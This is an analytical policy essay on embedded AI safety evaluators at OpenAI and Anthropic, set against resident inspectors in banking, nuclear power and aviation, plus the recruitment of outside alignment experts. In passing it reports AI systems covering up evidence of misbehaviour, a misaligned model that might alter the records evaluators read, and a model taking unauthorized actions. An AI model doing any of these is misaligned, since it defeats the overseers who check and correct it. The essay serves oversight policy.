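Employees often know where the problems are, but under Apollo Research's terms, its team can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and none could read the company's Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work.

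OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but not a worried employee who wants to stay anonymous.

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule makes some sense, since employees can be wrong and a rumour in an official report could do real damage. An employee's tip can still help the team decide where to look, but the team may not be able to verify it if the evidence lies outside the material they can inspect.

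Employees have reason to be careful about what they tell outside reviewers. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's stated reason was that he had shared a document about safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback. He said that he had removed anything sensitive, but that OpenAI considered part of it confidential. California's whistleblower protections might not cover what employees tell an embedded evaluator, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor a colleague. A company that wanted its staff to talk openly could promise in writing not to punish anyone for what they tell evaluators.

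### Altman's promise

OpenAI's pilots do not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable". Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for useful investigations, but he notes that the company presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic started with broader access, although it has the same valuable secrets to protect and might reasonably have started small too.

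OpenAI's relationship with Apollo Research soon became strained. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had announced four areas of study less than three weeks earlier. OpenAI may have meant only the first stage, which is about training. But Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and researchers at Nightingale thought it might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

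The public knows about this dispute because Apollo Research insisted on the right to describe the limits on its work. If reviewers cannot disclose such limits, readers of a report that found no problems might not realise how little the reviewers were able to examine.

### METR's first assessments of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic published on 5 November. It covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If the speed-up is large and growing, recursive self-improvement may be close, and there may be little time left to arrange a slowdown.

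The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

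METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

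When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled overall, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR stressed that this estimate was also very uncertain, and that other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

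AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This simplifies METR's conclusion, because well-specified tasks are only part of what an AI model can do, and the easiest part to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the estimate is several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s timeline, and highlights METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

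#### The early warning threshold

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The disputed claim in the public version of Anthropic's report was that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, the private version called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of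 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Both descriptions are accurate, but they would have very different effects if the threshold triggered a slowdown. Nobody can measure research speed well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic also set the threshold, made the estimate and decided how to describe it. A rule based on such a number would need to specify who decides close cases, or require action when the estimate nears the threshold.

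The disagreement also took a long time to become public. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered, twice as long as OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027*. Some of the delay came from the timing of Anthropic's report, and METR might have spoken sooner if it had found something alarming. Its other assessment appeared only a week after the work ended, so redaction doesn't have to take months.

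#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a good reason, especially for anyone who wants a slowdown. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them would help its competitors do the same. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much of the deleted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable.

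METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, although some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. A second group of outside experts would be most useful here, but the redactions prevent them from checking METR's interpretation. Anthropic could let another evaluator read the unredacted version under the same confidentiality rules. It could also send that version to government officials, who would need the evidence if they ever had to decide on a slowdown.

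### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for accountants, who would usually have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose accounts they were checking. METR also has a tie to OpenAI, because it began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September.

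The financial ties are weaker. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it received free use of the company's models. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need an AI company's money. But it does need access to secret information, and a group whose influence depends on that access has a reason not to upset the company that provides it.

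METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey used as evidence had too few participants and poorly designed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

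In both May and November, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Their disagreement about the evidence caused the company some embarrassment but did not require it to stop anything. Nobody yet knows how either organisation would behave if METR thought Anthropic should shut down its best model during a close race.

The criticism about size is harder to answer. Two and a half full-time staff can investigate one question well, but they can't follow everything in a company with thousands of employees and far more AI agents. METR has money to grow if it can find qualified people. More evaluators would also increase the security risk, because spies could target each one to reach the company's secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

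Companies limit this risk by having evaluators work on company equipment. But if the company's own AI helps to run its computers, as Agent-4 does at OpenBrain, a misaligned model might alter the records that the evaluators read. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools that record AI activity as carefully as other critical security systems.

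METR has said in the past that it did not mean to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight. No law requires Anthropic to keep working with METR, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Doing so would attract attention, which gives METR some protection. But a company could also reduce access gradually, and outsiders would notice only if the evaluators were free to tell them. The right to describe restrictions, which Apollo Research and Transluce both negotiated with OpenAI, may therefore matter more than some of the access.

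### The powers to see, speak, advise and halt

The evaluators have different degrees of power to see what a company is doing, speak about it publicly and advise the people who make decisions, but none of them can halt the work.

| | See | Speak | Advise | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what employees can see | Yes, with redactions | Yes | No |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run and its monitoring records | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | Yes | No |
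| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and records | Yes, with redactions, and may describe its restrictions | Yes | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected tests | Only about released models, with redactions | Yes, including a board committee | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Some findings | Yes, as its main task | No |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic could give METR's findings more influence without giving METR complete control. For example, it could promise to suspend internal use of a model for two weeks whenever METR reported strong evidence of serious misalignment, and let its directors decide what to do next. METR might hesitate to accept, since a false alarm could badly hurt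 the company and lead it to end METR's access. METR would also share responsibility for a decision not to stop.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models could be a good time to use such a power, because a review then would add little delay. Two weeks is too short for an investigation like METR's first, which took 11 weeks, but evaluators who already knew the company's systems could do a narrower check. At present, if they found a serious problem on the thirteenth day, they would have to persuade Anthropic to wait longer.

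## How have resident inspectors worked in banking, nuclear power and aviation?

Inspectors inside companies have often found signs of trouble in time, but getting anyone to act on them has been much harder. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from federal examiners when it failed in 2023. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order in 2001 to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor, then let it run for several more weeks. Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the aviation regulator knew about a dangerous test result and didn't report it. All these people had more legal authority than the evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI.

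### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. By law, its examiners may investigate "all the affairs of the bank" and question officers under oath (GovInfo, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*). In 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 per bank, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Some worked in OCC offices and others inside the banks. The Federal Reserve also has its own examiners.

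An OCC examiner who finds a significant problem can send the bank's directors a written warning called a "matter requiring attention". For worse problems, the agency can order the bank to stop a practice and can even take control of the bank. Banks pay fees that fund the OCC, but they don't set the examiners' salaries. The head of each large bank's examination team must move to another bank every five years. Leaders of smaller teams at the bank must move every ten years, and GAO found that switching to a different subject at the same bank counted as a move.

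The rotation rules are meant to prevent regulatory capture, which GAO defines as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense because of those interests' actions. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because examiners depend on a bank for information, may hope to work there, and can come to see things the way its staff do.

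#### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wanted to know why its supervisors had missed the danger. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, commissioned a study from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, as Beim (2014) later told the Senate. Beim's report described examiners who deferred to banks, were afraid to speak up and softened their findings until everyone could agree. He recommended hiring people who would challenge the banks and their own colleagues.

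In 2011 the New York Fed placed Carmen Segarra, a compliance lawyer, inside Goldman Sachs. She appeared to be exactly the kind of examiner Beim had called for, according to ProPublica. She concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months because she refused.

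ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* describes about 46 hours of recordings that Segarra had secretly made. In one, a senior supervisor calls a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". Fortune's *How Wall Street defies regulation* (2014) reports that the examiners questioned Goldman about the deal and then mainly congratulated themselves. Segarra complained that information at the Fed "just ends up in a vacuum".

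The New York Fed told reporters that it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds", according to PBS. Goldman said it had long taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and pointed out that she had applied to work there and been turned down. The recordings come from one side of an employment dispute and cover a single bank, but they fit what Beim had heard from other staff two years earlier. Before a Senate hearing on regulatory capture, the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether senior officials heard examiners' views, according to ProPublica's *Fed Tapes*. Dudley told senators that supervision was stronger than ever.

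A judge threw out Segarra's lawsuit against the New York Fed in 2014 because the whistleblower law she relied on covered violations of laws and regulations, and the standard she had applied to Goldman was only Federal Reserve guidance. No court decided why the New York Fed had dismissed her.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can be slow to act even after finding serious weaknesses, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank grew so quickly that in 2021 it moved into a category that gets a larger, dedicated supervisory team. That November, the new team sent the bank six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals. The team also considered rating the bank's governance "deficient", but the officials involved decided they lacked enough support for a downgrade so soon after their predecessors had called the bank satisfactory.

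Supervisors downgraded the bank in August 2022. The Federal Reserve's rules presume that enforcement action will follow such a downgrade, but set no deadline. Officials were still drafting the agreement when the bank failed on 10 March 2023, 16 months after the liquidity findings. Staff later told reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they had dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they didn't expect policymakers to pursue it.

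The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors and a "less assertive" approach to supervision. Michael Barr, who led the review, wanted tougher rules, so he had some reason to emphasise the last point. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) offered a different explanation, that examiners had become distracted from the basic risks to a bank's survival. The list of open warnings gives this some support, since only seven of the 31 were directly about liquidity or interest rates, which brought the bank down, while many were about computer security. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that examiners should have looked much harder at rising interest rates.

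Both explanations could be right. The examiners gave too little attention to the most dangerous problem, and their superiors were slow to act on the problems they did find.

#### Does supervision change what banks do?

Economists have found that supervision reduces risk-taking. In 1983, a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that examinations then became less frequent and that the associations in that region took more risks than similar ones elsewhere.

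Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser of the New York Fed compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and steadier earnings, but didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

Ratings also depend on who examines the bank. Some state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, and Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often as state examiners did. But none of these studies separates the effect of stationing examiners inside a bank from the effect of more or stricter supervision.

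Stationing examiners inside a bank may even do harm. In 2013 the OCC invited senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its work. In a report published by the OCC (2013), they recommended moving most resident examiners into shared government offices, because residents talked too little to examiners at other banks and some had stayed so long that they might "get stale" or assume a bank's controls were adequate because they had nothing to compare them with. They also found no evidence that, above some minimum, supervision improves in proportion to the number of examiners. The OCC reduced the number of residents the next year, according to American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks*, and a follow-up review published by the OCC (2016) concluded that its supervision had become more effective.

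Regulators have narrowed bank supervision further in 2026. In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). The OCC then limited how many days examiners may spend at a bank (Sanneh, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, 2026). The Federal Reserve plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026). The August change addresses the complaint that examiners were distracted. The Federal Reserve's plan looks riskier, since a similar change in 2018 delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

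When inspectors work on site, highly sensitive information need not leave the premises, an advantage AI companies should appreciate. In July the bank regulators proposed using on-site work more often for this reason (Sanneh, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, 2026).

### Nuclear resident inspectors

In the 1970s, nuclear inspectors travelled to plants from regional offices and spent much of their time checking the operators' records. The NRC approved a resident programme in 1977 so that inspectors could watch the work themselves. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC expanded the programme to at least two residents per plant.

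Resident inspectors at nuclear plants have access close to what AI evaluators call "employee-like", but theirs is a legal right. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC's regulations require operators to give residents free office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Residents usually stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The government pays their salaries, and they may not own shares in the companies they inspect. Operators' fees fund most of the NRC's budget, but the NRC sets those fees.

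A resident can't personally shut down a reactor. But each plant's licence lists conditions under which the operator must do so, and the NRC can issue an order that takes effect immediately.

#### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which engineers had not designed for the purpose, was still holding in the reactor's pressure.

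There had been signs for years. Rust particles had been clogging air filters since 1999, and photographs from the refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed reddish deposits on the lid. An NRC inspector at the plant saw an internal report about the deposits but didn't recognise what they meant. The NRC knew about similar cracks and corrosion at other plants, but its own task force later found that it had not followed up on them properly. The residents had all the access they needed but didn't know enough to interpret what they saw.

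The operator, FirstEnergy, also misled the NRC. In 2006 it admitted that employees had made false statements about earlier inspections of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

The NRC could still have acted before anyone found the hole. In August 2001, after cracks appeared at other reactors, it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, then accepted a compromise that let the plant run until mid-February.

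The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had partly wanted to save the company money, and that the agency had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The law instead requires the NRC to have reasonable assurance that a plant is safe. The NRC's chairman disputed the criticism. But 20 years later, the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank described a similar change, saying they felt that the burden of proof had moved from the banks to them.

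No American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Resident inspectors may deserve some of the credit, but after the accident the industry also improved training, control rooms and the sharing of information between plants, so nobody can say how much.

### Aircraft certification by company employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft. Since 1950, Congress has allowed it to delegate some of this work to private individuals, including manufacturers' employees. These employees know the aircraft well and have excellent access, but the manufacturer pays them, and they don't have to rotate.

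In 2009 Boeing began selecting these representatives itself and having them report to its own managers. It had about 1,500 of them during the certification of the 737 MAX, while the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. The FAA at first kept much of the work on the MAX for itself, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

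The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. MCAS activated in response to bad readings and contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and considered the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that at least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this test, but none told the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful without making sure the right FAA officials understood the change. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential "undue pressure".

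The FAA was also slow to use its powers. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after most other countries had already done so. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other Boeing safety questions.

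Commercial flying became extremely safe under decades of delegation. But airliners make millions of flights a year, so engineers learn from many small failures. An AI developer might have no small failures to learn from before its first serious one with a model like Agent-4.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve Boeing's representatives individually, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The FAA also became more willing to slow Boeing down. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, it sent more inspectors into the factories and limited production to 38 of the aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. This may be the closest precedent for pacing an AI company, because the regulator limited a company's production rate based partly on what inspectors saw in its factories, and the company stayed in business.

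### What AI reviewers have and lack

The table compares the three systems with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | Bank examiners | Nuclear residents | Boeing's representatives on the MAX | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | By law | By law | As employees | By agreement |
| Power to compel correction | The agency has it | The agency has it | The FAA has it | None |
| Rotation | Five years for team heads at the OCC | Usually seven years | None required | No public rule |
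| Who pays them | The agency, from bank fees | The agency, mostly from operators' fees | Boeing | METR |
| Who hears a warning | Senior regulators | Senior regulators | Boeing managers, who may tell the FAA | Anthropic, then the public after redactions |
| Main standards | Financial rules and handbooks | Licence conditions | Airworthiness rules | Anthropic's own commitments |

METR compares well on pay, and its staff have worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can compare companies in a way that many resident bank examiners couldn't. Access and the power to compel correction are harder to get, but Congress could grant both in a single law. Someone senior would still have to be willing to use that power. Regulators hesitated over Silicon Valley Bank, Davis-Besse and the Boeing 737 MAX even though acting would have put only one company at a disadvantage. Officials might also worry that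 stopping the leading AI project would hand the lead to China.

Compared with these industries, AI's biggest gap is in standards. A bank examiner can consult handbooks such as the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2022). Davis-Besse's licence prohibited any leakage through the reactor vessel wall, so once inspectors had found a leak, nobody could argue about whether it was acceptable. Under aviation rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. AI has no agreed test for whether a model is aligned, and no agreed threshold for how much evidence of deception is too much. Without such standards, an evaluator's warning is an expert opinion, which a company can answer with another. An inspector who relies on a standard without legal force may also have little protection, as Segarra discovered.

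Evaluators can still check specific promises, such as whether a company monitored all internal use of a model or whether Anthropic kept to its 14-day waiting period. Breaches of such promises are easy to prove. But a company could keep every promise and still have a dangerous model, much as Silicon Valley Bank could have fixed most of its computer security problems and failed anyway.

Another approach is to make the company prove safety by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers would only need to find a serious flaw in the argument, not show that the model was misaligned. This suits a field without settled tests, because the company has to say what would count as evidence and the reviewers can challenge it. However, reviewers would sometimes reject a safe model, and nobody yet knows how to write a convincing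 safety case for one as capable as Agent-4.

Davis-Besse shows that officials can drift back towards requiring proof of danger even when the law requires the company to prove safety. A deadline would make this harder. If internal use of a model stopped automatically unless reviewers accepted the safety case within two weeks, officials would have to decide, under their own names, to let the work continue. At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, supervisors could delay for months without ever deciding not to act.

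Regulators should also keep a record of disagreements. GAO found that the OCC didn't require examination teams to document the internal deliberations behind major decisions, and made them delete drafts of key documents. GAO made nine recommendations, including better records, and the OCC disagreed with five of them. If AI reviewers' superiors had to keep dissenting opinions and answer them in writing, it would be harder to lose a warning or punish the reviewer who wrote it.

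All of this requires reviewers who understand what they are looking at, and the Davis-Besse inspector did not. The OCC took about five years on average to train a fully accredited examiner, even though bank examination has established handbooks and many experienced teachers.

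## Where would the outside experts come from, and how soon could they start?

There are probably several dozen suitable experts outside the leading AI companies, and a determined government could have them working inside one of those companies in about a month. An ordinary Top Secret clearance takes about eight months. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down in October 2027 and the project builds superintelligence in April 2028, so experts who waited for ordinary clearances would arrive after superintelligence had been built.

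### What it takes to quintuple a team

A team that grows fivefold by adding 40 people began with 10. Kokotajlo and colleagues count only researchers who have spent at least a year on aligning superhuman AI. OpenBrain's secret project also has 25 people working on security, monitoring and control, and 15 who assess dangerous capabilities. Adding 40 newcomers to all 50 would bring the total to 90, less than double.

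Estimates for real companies depend just as much on who is counted. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought in 2025 that each frontier company had between zero and a few dozen people working on superhuman alignment. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted safety staff of every kind. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 were at OpenAI and a reported two or three at xAI.

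Forty newcomers would increase a safety staff of 200 by only a fifth. A company with 30 specialists in superhuman alignment would need 120 more to quintuple that group. The scenario's claim is therefore most plausible for a company that has neglected alignment, but that company would have few people who could explain its systems to the newcomers.

### How many researchers there are

In September 2025, organisations working on technical AI safety employed the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff on it.

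| Employer | Approximate technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 |
| University groups | 130 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| METR and Apollo Research | 50 |
| Other nonprofits and companies | 300 |

These figures are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and some guesswork. They are probably too low for the developers, and they include only 50 people at the UK institute, which has more than 100 technical staff. They also leave out academics who study AI safety without using that label. But the last row includes one organisation twice, as well as about 50 people at training programmes and shared offices. Those corrections give a total of about 450 people who worked on technical safety outside the developers.

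Few of them have exactly the right speciality. OpenBrain's recruits have to reconstruct Agent-4's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. About 120 of the 620 specialised in interpretability, and 40 of those worked at Anthropic. If half of the other 80 were American citizens, and half of those were willing and free to leave their jobs, the project would get 20. Only about a dozen people specialised in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned.

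Younger researchers are much easier to find. AI safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. Many could run experiments or read transcripts, but few would have the year of experience that Kokotajlo and colleagues require.

Recruiting the "hundreds" who join OpenBrain by January 2028 is a bigger problem. If the number of independent researchers kept growing at its recent rate of 21% a year, it would rise from 450 to about 700 by then. Taking 300 of them would remove more than two-fifths of the people who teach the next generation, test models for governments and evaluate other companies. China's alignment researchers would probably be unavailable, which would make the pool smaller.

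However, OpenBrain might not have to take so many experts from universities and evaluators. In the story, much of the staff of its five closed rivals joins OpenBrain in November. By Olson's count, the three companies other than OpenAI together had about 170 safety staff. People like these could make up a large part of the second wave, and they already know how a frontier developer works.

A company can also reassign its own engineers. Anthropic moved about 150 of them to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenBrain has 140 capabilities researchers inside the secret project who already have clearances and accounts. Some could help the alignment team on the day of the vote, but they would have less alignment experience, and many would have helped build the model under suspicion.

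### Security clearances

OpenBrain's contract with the military requires clearances for everyone who works on its models. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. An expert who applied for Top Secret on 1 October 2027 would receive it around 31 May 2028.

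The government's own figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review* (2026) gives average processing times of 205 days for Top Secret clearances and 92 days for Secret, but these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that government-wide averages also include a very large number of military recruits. GAO also notes that several intelligence organisations had not recorded their processing times accurately.

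The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates, from incomplete agency reports, that about 80% of new workers can start after a preliminary decision, without waiting for the final one. The preliminary decision is based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few database checks. Agencies have until the end of fiscal year 2028 to meet the council's target of 45 days for such decisions in most high-risk cases. Even if they met it early, the experts would not be able to start by October.

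Contractors' employees can also receive interim clearances after similar checks. An interim clearance can let someone begin classified work within weeks, but the government can withdraw it without allowing an appeal. It also usually doesn't give access to the most restricted programmes, which would probably include OpenBrain's project.

A president can grant clearances faster than the usual process allows. On 20 January 2025, Trump gave certain White House staff immediate interim clearances at the highest level for up to six months, before the usual investigations were complete. A similar order could admit alignment researchers in a day. But a hurried check could let in a spy, and the project in the story has already had several.

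The citizenship requirement is harder to get around. Only American citizens can normally hold a clearance, and the limited access available to foreigners does not extend to Top Secret material. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China and 37% in the US. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so these figures are only a rough guide to citizenship. But admitting only citizens would exclude many good candidates, including most staff of the UK institute. Close allies can vouch for people they have cleared, which would help with the British staff.

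Vetting would also exclude many of the experts the committee wanted if officials applied the standards that pushed AI safety sympathisers out of OpenBrain in May. Those former employees might be the best recruits, since they already know the company's systems.

### Jobs, shares and secrets

Some experts would have to break or renegotiate a contract before joining. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months as one constraint on hiring by new AI labs. California doesn't enforce these agreements, so they matter more for researchers in places such as London. An employer could waive a non-compete in an emergency, but a competitor might refuse unless the government had already closed the competitor's project. Academics would need leave from teaching, and staff at an evaluator might have to abandon an assessment of another company.

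Owning shares creates a different conflict of interest. Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A former employee who kept 0.001% of the company would own $10 million of stock in one of OpenBrain's real-world counterparts. If that person advised shutting down a competitor's best model, their stock could rise in value as a result.

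If the experts advised the government as temporary officials, federal law would generally bar them from working on matters that affected their own investments, unless the amounts were small or the agency granted a waiver. If OpenBrain hired them directly, its own policies would apply instead. In either case, they would know before investors did that the leading AI project was in trouble, so they would have to stop trading AI shares and perhaps let somebody else manage their money.

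Confidentiality agreements could deter the most independent candidates. An academic might accept a temporary ban on publishing but refuse a permanent one, or refuse any agreement that prevented them from warning Congress. Companies could prepare a standard contract in advance, because negotiating 40 separate ones during a crisis would waste days. The contract could protect technical secrets but let experts report serious dangers to named officials.

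### From invitation to useful work

The table gives a plausible timetable for each process. Apart from the average clearance time, the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Fast process | Ordinary process |
|---|---|---|
| Choose people and agree terms | 3 days | 30 days |
| Leave current work | 4 days | During the clearance |
| Get access to secret material | 7 days, by special order | 243 days |
| Learn the project's models and tools | 14 days | 30 days |
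| Total | 28 days | 303 days |

If invitations went out on 1 October 2027, the experts would be able to do useful work from 29 October under the fast process and from 30 July 2028 under the ordinary one. Both dates are too late for the story, in which everything from the leaked memo to the training of Safer-1 happens in October. That leaves perhaps two weeks to recruit and induct the experts. They could question frozen copies of a model before they understood everything about the company, so two weeks might be enough if almost nothing went wrong.

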